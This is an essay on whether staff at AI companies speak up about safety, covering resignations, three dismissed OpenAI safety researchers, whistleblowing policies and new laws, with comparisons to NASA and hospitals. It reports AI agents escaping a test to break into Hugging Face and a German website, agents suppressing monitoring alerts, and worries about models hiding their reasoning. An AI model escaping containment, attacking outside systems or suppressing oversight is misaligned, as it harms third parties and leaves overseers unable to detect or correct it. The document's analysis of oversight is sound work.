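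That success rate is weak evidence about ordinary concerns. Disaster inquiries cover warnings that failed, whereas a list of well-known whistleblowers covers warnings that attracted attention. The list would leave out an engineer whose manager quietly fixed the problem or quietly ignored it.

The named case closest to AI safety is Daniel Kokotajlo's. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him for life from criticising the company. By refusing, he risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million to $2 million, roughly 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The agreement also forbade signatories from mentioning it, so the public did not learn its terms until he refused. The day after the news site Vox described the agreements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would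 not cancel anyone's shares.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risk-related concerns, set up anonymous reporting and refrain from retaliation. Six of them signed anonymously. Saunders (2024), who signed by name, told the US Senate that he had left OpenAI because he had "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions by themselves. He sounds closer to the NHS staff who expect no action than to those who fear punishment.

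No published study appears to measure how often staff at AI companies voice or withhold safety concerns. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues agreed and kept quiet. Carrillo and colleagues asked trainees whether they had stayed silent about a risk in the past four weeks. The same question would work just as well at an AI company if an outside body held the answers.

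### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Two colleagues of the Anthropic researcher who resigned, both still working there, agreed with him under their own names (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal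 capacity that more senior people are more concerned.

No serving manager at NASA or Thiokol announced that the shuttle might well kill its crew, whereas at Anthropic, at least, staff can apparently express extreme fears about AI in general. Specific fears are harder to voice in public because model designs and the details of failed tests are usually secret, so public warnings tend to be alarming and vague. A precise warning such as "the next design will hide its reasoning from us" is much more useful to a manager than "AI might kill everyone", but precise warnings stay inside the company, where outsiders can't see how managers respond.

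People who resign to raise a concern can speak more freely, but they lose access to the evidence and can no longer object in internal meetings. Two researchers left publicly in February 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote that "the world is in peril".

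### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI involved a specific safety concern. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it to catch a model misbehaving. Two safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, worried about new designs that would reason for longer but write less of it down. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni sent a proposal against such designs to a company chat group that included the chief scientist. By his account, he discussed a later version with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it, without company secrets, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

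In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to conduct a limited inquiry, and made Korbak its technical contact. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about a confidential technique in OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to the suspected leaker to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

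The two sides give different reasons for the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He described that communication as his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email with access it had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". All three researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

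The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Any company would investigate a leak about its most valuable designs, and staff who raise safety concerns can also break rules. But OceanGate likewise accused David Lochridge of sharing confidential information after he had objected to the Titan's hull. When a company dismisses someone who has both pressed an unwelcome concern and talked to outsiders, colleagues can't easily tell which of the two led to the dismissal.

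Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This account is second-hand, and Korbak is in dispute with the company. The researchers made a more modest and more believable claim in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and that employees no longer knew where they stood, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Staff who are unsure of the rules will probably avoid even some things the rules allow. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives have since asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

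### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and announced a revised version in January 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the policy forbids retaliation, lets employees report anonymously through a 24-hour phone line and confirms their right to go to government agencies. Trade secrets remain confidential except in disclosures that the law protects. The company's Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of legal or policy violations, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee.

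Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the role of the legal team, which would also defend the company if the concern led to a lawsuit. Security's involvement is awkward too, since security staff investigated the three researchers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name anyone to judge a technical concern that involves no rule-breaking, such as Balesni's about future designs. NASA's formal dissent procedure, whatever its faults, sends such disagreements to the next level of management.

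According to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy as of January 2026, while Anthropic had shared details and promised to publish the rest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't stop staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. These scores are based on what companies have written down, and OpenAI already had a written policy when the three dismissals unsettled its staff.

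Contract terms can also discourage people from speaking up even when they may be unenforceable. In October 2026 staff at Google DeepMind in Britain found a clause that banned them from criticising Google for life. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, one employee told the Washington Post that an unenforceable ban could only be there to intimidate people. Google removed the lifetime ban for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged, though an executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the ban against people who leave.

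### New legal protections

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that these laws were little use to the people who signed the 2024 letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal. Newer laws protect some people who report risks of this kind.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
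|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, with the Whistleblower Directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
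| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger | Before Congress since May 2025 |

California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The largest developers must let covered staff report such dangers anonymously inside the company, and must tell them each month what has happened to the report. The updates could help with the feeling that speaking up is futile, which anti-retaliation rules don't address. If a covered employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

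The California law's main weakness is that it covers only some employees. Coxon, who worked on training methods, might not have qualified. The law also protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them. It seems not to cover Korbak's conversations with METR, though it might cover concerns he raised with his own managers.

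The European directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive covers breaches of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may be a breach.

The American bill goes furthest, because it treats a company's failure to respond to a specific danger as a violation, so an employee could report that managers had not listened. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

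### Whether anyone warned OpenAI before July

The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one.

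"Ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If an engineer saw agents contacting outside websites in June and a manager told her not to worry, the company ignored a warning. If nobody was reading the logs, the company missed the activity and nobody raised a warning. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI about researchers' suggestion that by June the company had known its agents had hijacked a German website and had cut off the agents' access. That would show that somebody acted on one incident, but not that anyone warned of worse to come.

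It isn't publicly clear whether any OpenAI employee warned that the test environment could fail. The same is true of Anthropic, whose models also got into outside systems during tests. METR's inquiry was limited and focused on the agents' logs. Casar pointed out in a follow-up letter that METR left open whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Korbak's warnings were about the loss of models' written reasoning, which OpenAI's researchers later used to investigate the attack, so those warnings weren't predictions of the attack.

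The Rogers Commission could collect memos and question engineers under oath within weeks. No public inquiry appears to have done the same for the AI incidents, although California's lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to hand over its internal messages. According to the complaint, the company has so far answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted letters.

### How companies respond to warnings

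Conclusions about AI companies rest either on evidence observed at those companies or on analogies with hospitals, cockpits or NASA. An analogy holds only if the conditions that produced the original result are similar at AI companies.

Cockpit recordings suggest that the effect of a warning often depends heavily on the listener. AI companies appear to receive plenty of warnings. The 1,300 signatures, the letters and the resignations all reached executives, and some executives agreed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky and that he favoured slowing down. Yet on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

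In a cockpit, that might count as token listening, where the captain agrees and then does something else. But Pachocki wanted binding rules for every company as well as voluntary steps, and someone can sincerely support such rules while keeping pace with competitors. A captain who agrees that the plane should land can land it, whereas an AI executive can stop only his own company's work, and he may think that stopping alone would just put a less careful company ahead.

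According to Nolan, however, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training after the summer's incidents while they investigated what their models had done, partly in response to growing concerns such as those in the July letter. This is evidence that leading AI companies will delay expensive work over a safety problem. It is weaker evidence that they listen to their staff, because the attack on Hugging Face was public by then and might have forced a pause even without the letter.

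The finding about listening applies best to concerns about a company's own models, because managers at the company can act on them. The claim that better listening would also prevent harm at AI companies rests on analogy, and the evidence for it is incomplete even in aviation.

### Courses and scripts

Speaking-up courses for hospital staff have mostly had weak or short-lived effects when researchers compared them with an untrained group. No trial appears to have tested such a course at an AI company, so any prediction relies on analogy. The analogy seems strong, though, because the main obstacles in the known AI cases have little to do with how people word their concerns. Korbak and his colleagues wrote a four-page letter and had access to board members, but they had no settled rule on what they could tell an auditor. Korbak has since asked companies for one. The nurses in the dofetilide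 case also knew what to say but had no one to call.

Training might do more to help people notice dangers. The respiratory therapy students who missed the doctor's dirty gloves had nothing to report, and neither does an engineer who never opens the agents' logs. But training can't help people notice what a system hides from them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the complaint against the company described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

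Scripts such as CUS suit a danger that both people can see and one of them can stop within minutes. Most of the concerns that AI staff have described are long-running, about designs, shortened safety tests or the speed of development. For example, one anonymous case collected by AIWI concerns reports in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety tests of major models from months to days. Someone with that concern has time to gather figures and write a memo, and adding the CUS phrase "I'm uncomfortable" would not strengthen it.

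A runaway agent is different. An engineer who noticed strange traffic on the first evening of the July attack would have had a day or more to stop it, which is longer than an operating team usually has but short for a committee. She would need a number to call, permission to wake somebody and a rule that work stops until that person has looked into it. The hospital's escalation list seems a better model for this than a ladder of phrases, but this is an analogy, and nobody has measured the list's effect.

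### Proving that a model is safe

Before Challenger's last launch, whether the lack of data on cold seals counted for or against flying depended on who had to prove their case. The main condition behind that finding, thin evidence, also holds at AI companies. Gladstone's report argued that tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but cannot confirm that a model has none. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote it, used Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette.

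If tests can never confirm that a model is safe, a company that demanded complete proof would never release anything. NASA couldn't prove that a shuttle was safe either, but it could ask whether the motor was within the temperature range engineers had tested. An AI company can similarly ask whether its tests cover a model that seems more capable than any before it. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training to investigate, they in effect put the burden of proof on the case for continuing, since nobody seems to have had to prove first that continuing would do serious harm.

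Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic had reportedly circulated. To halt the training of a model, the US government would have to convince a judge that the risk was imminent, explain how the harm would happen and show that no milder measure would work. The judge's order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and its risks, thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would meet this standard.

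A government should have to justify shutting down part of a private business, so it is reasonable for it to bear some burden of proof. However, an official would face the same problem as Boisjoly, who had to show that a failure was coming when he had evidence only that the risk had grown. An employee's warning would be of little use in that court unless it specified when and how the failure would happen. There is evidence that people are fighting over the burden of proof for AI, but the view that it will decide particular releases is an analogy to Thiokol, where it apparently was decisive.

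### Telling someone outside

NASA's reporting system for aviation works because pilots trust NASA to hide their names and because the regulator waives most penalties for honest mistakes. AI staff can now report to several outside bodies too. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for them, described in Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, and California law protects certain reports to that state's attorney general.

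Both offices prosecute companies, and pilots were afraid to report to the FAA because it could suspend their licences. The comparison is imperfect because most AI staff would be reporting what their employer does, and they have more to fear from the employer than from the state. They would need protection against dismissal and the loss of shares, which the aviation waiver doesn't provide.

Anonymity is also harder to guarantee at AI companies than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same routes, so a report without a name could have come from many of them, whereas only a few dozen people may know about a particular model design. AIWI's anonymous cases include a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents and used it to work out who could have leaked material to journalists.

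Auditors such as METR might be better recipients, since they understand the technology and cannot fine anyone. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees and told its employees to share information with them. That removes the uncertainty Korbak complained of, except for some categories of information that Anthropic thinks could leak, including model designs. Balesni and Korbak's concern was about model designs, so an Anthropic researcher with the same concern might still not be allowed to explain it to METR.

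METR has no authority to stop a release, just as NASA's analysts can't close a runway. OpenAI also redacted some findings that METR wanted to publish from a trial of embedding its researchers. The case for a trusted outside recipient rests on a fairly good analogy with aviation. There is evidence from AI companies themselves that people need protection against their employer, because some have lost jobs or risked large sums after going outside the company or talking to outsiders, though the reasons for dismissal are sometimes disputed.

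### Where the comparison weakens

Pilots and engineers can usually refer to a numerical safety limit. American guidance accepts an airliner system failure that would cause a crash only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI companies set their own thresholds, but the industry has no threshold that everybody accepts. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent over a decade works out at roughly 1 per cent a year. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, which suggests that they disagreed less about the size of the danger than about how to respond to it. A nurse and a surgeon who both recognise that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong leg rarely disagree about what to do.

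The harm is also diffuse. A trainee obstetrician could picture the baby that might die, but someone worried about a model's design can't name a victim or a date. If the worst fears are right, though, decision-makers are in danger along with everyone else. Sharing the danger may encourage people to speak, as it seems to in cockpits, but it doesn't make leaders listen. Stockton Rush dismissed safety warnings about his submersible and later died in it.

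Commercial secrecy limits who can check a warning. Thiokol had to justify the joint to NASA, so NASA's engineers saw the erosion figures and could argue about them. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable right to see a model's design. An outside expert who hears that a new design is hard to monitor may be unable to check whether that is true.

Finally, AI companies have few accidents to learn from. Bristol's critics could compare the unit's death rate with a national figure and still took years to make their case, whereas there is no normal rate of AI disasters to compare against. However, the 80 or more losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI would be a large collection of near misses, and aviation learned a great deal from near misses. A shared, anonymised record of these incidents could show which warning signs came first, provided that companies also recorded who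 raised them.

### For and against using these findings

One argument for applying the earlier findings to AI companies is that the findings are about people rather than aircraft or anaesthetics. Experts at AI companies answer to managers with a schedule, evidence is fragmentary and ambiguous, and each release that goes well makes the next one look safer. Similar patterns appeared among surgeons, rocket engineers and pilots, who have little else in common, so it would be surprising if software engineers did not show them too. The interviews and cases also support this view, since staff describe distrust of official channels, doubts about whether speaking up will help and fear of quiet retaliation.

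AI staff differ from nurses in ways that could change the results. Many of them can find another job quickly, and two of the people who signed the 2024 letter after leaving OpenAI now work at Anthropic. Wiblin thinks companies listen partly because they fear losing such people, which is leverage a ward nurse rarely has. AI staff may also own shares that make silence far more profitable than it was for Boisjoly. Being able to change jobs makes speaking up easier and owning shares makes it harder, and without a survey nobody can say which matters more. AI companies could also adopt a remedy that doesn't work for them. Hospitals copied cockpit training for years before anyone properly tested whether it worked there, and most of the tests were disappointing.

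The objections weaken claims about outcomes more than claims about behaviour. By analogy, it is reasonable to expect AI staff to stay silent when they think nobody will act, and there is some direct evidence that they do. The belief that more speaking up would make AI safer rests on an analogy with fields where speaking up hasn't been firmly shown to improve safety, and where everyone involved at least recognised the danger.
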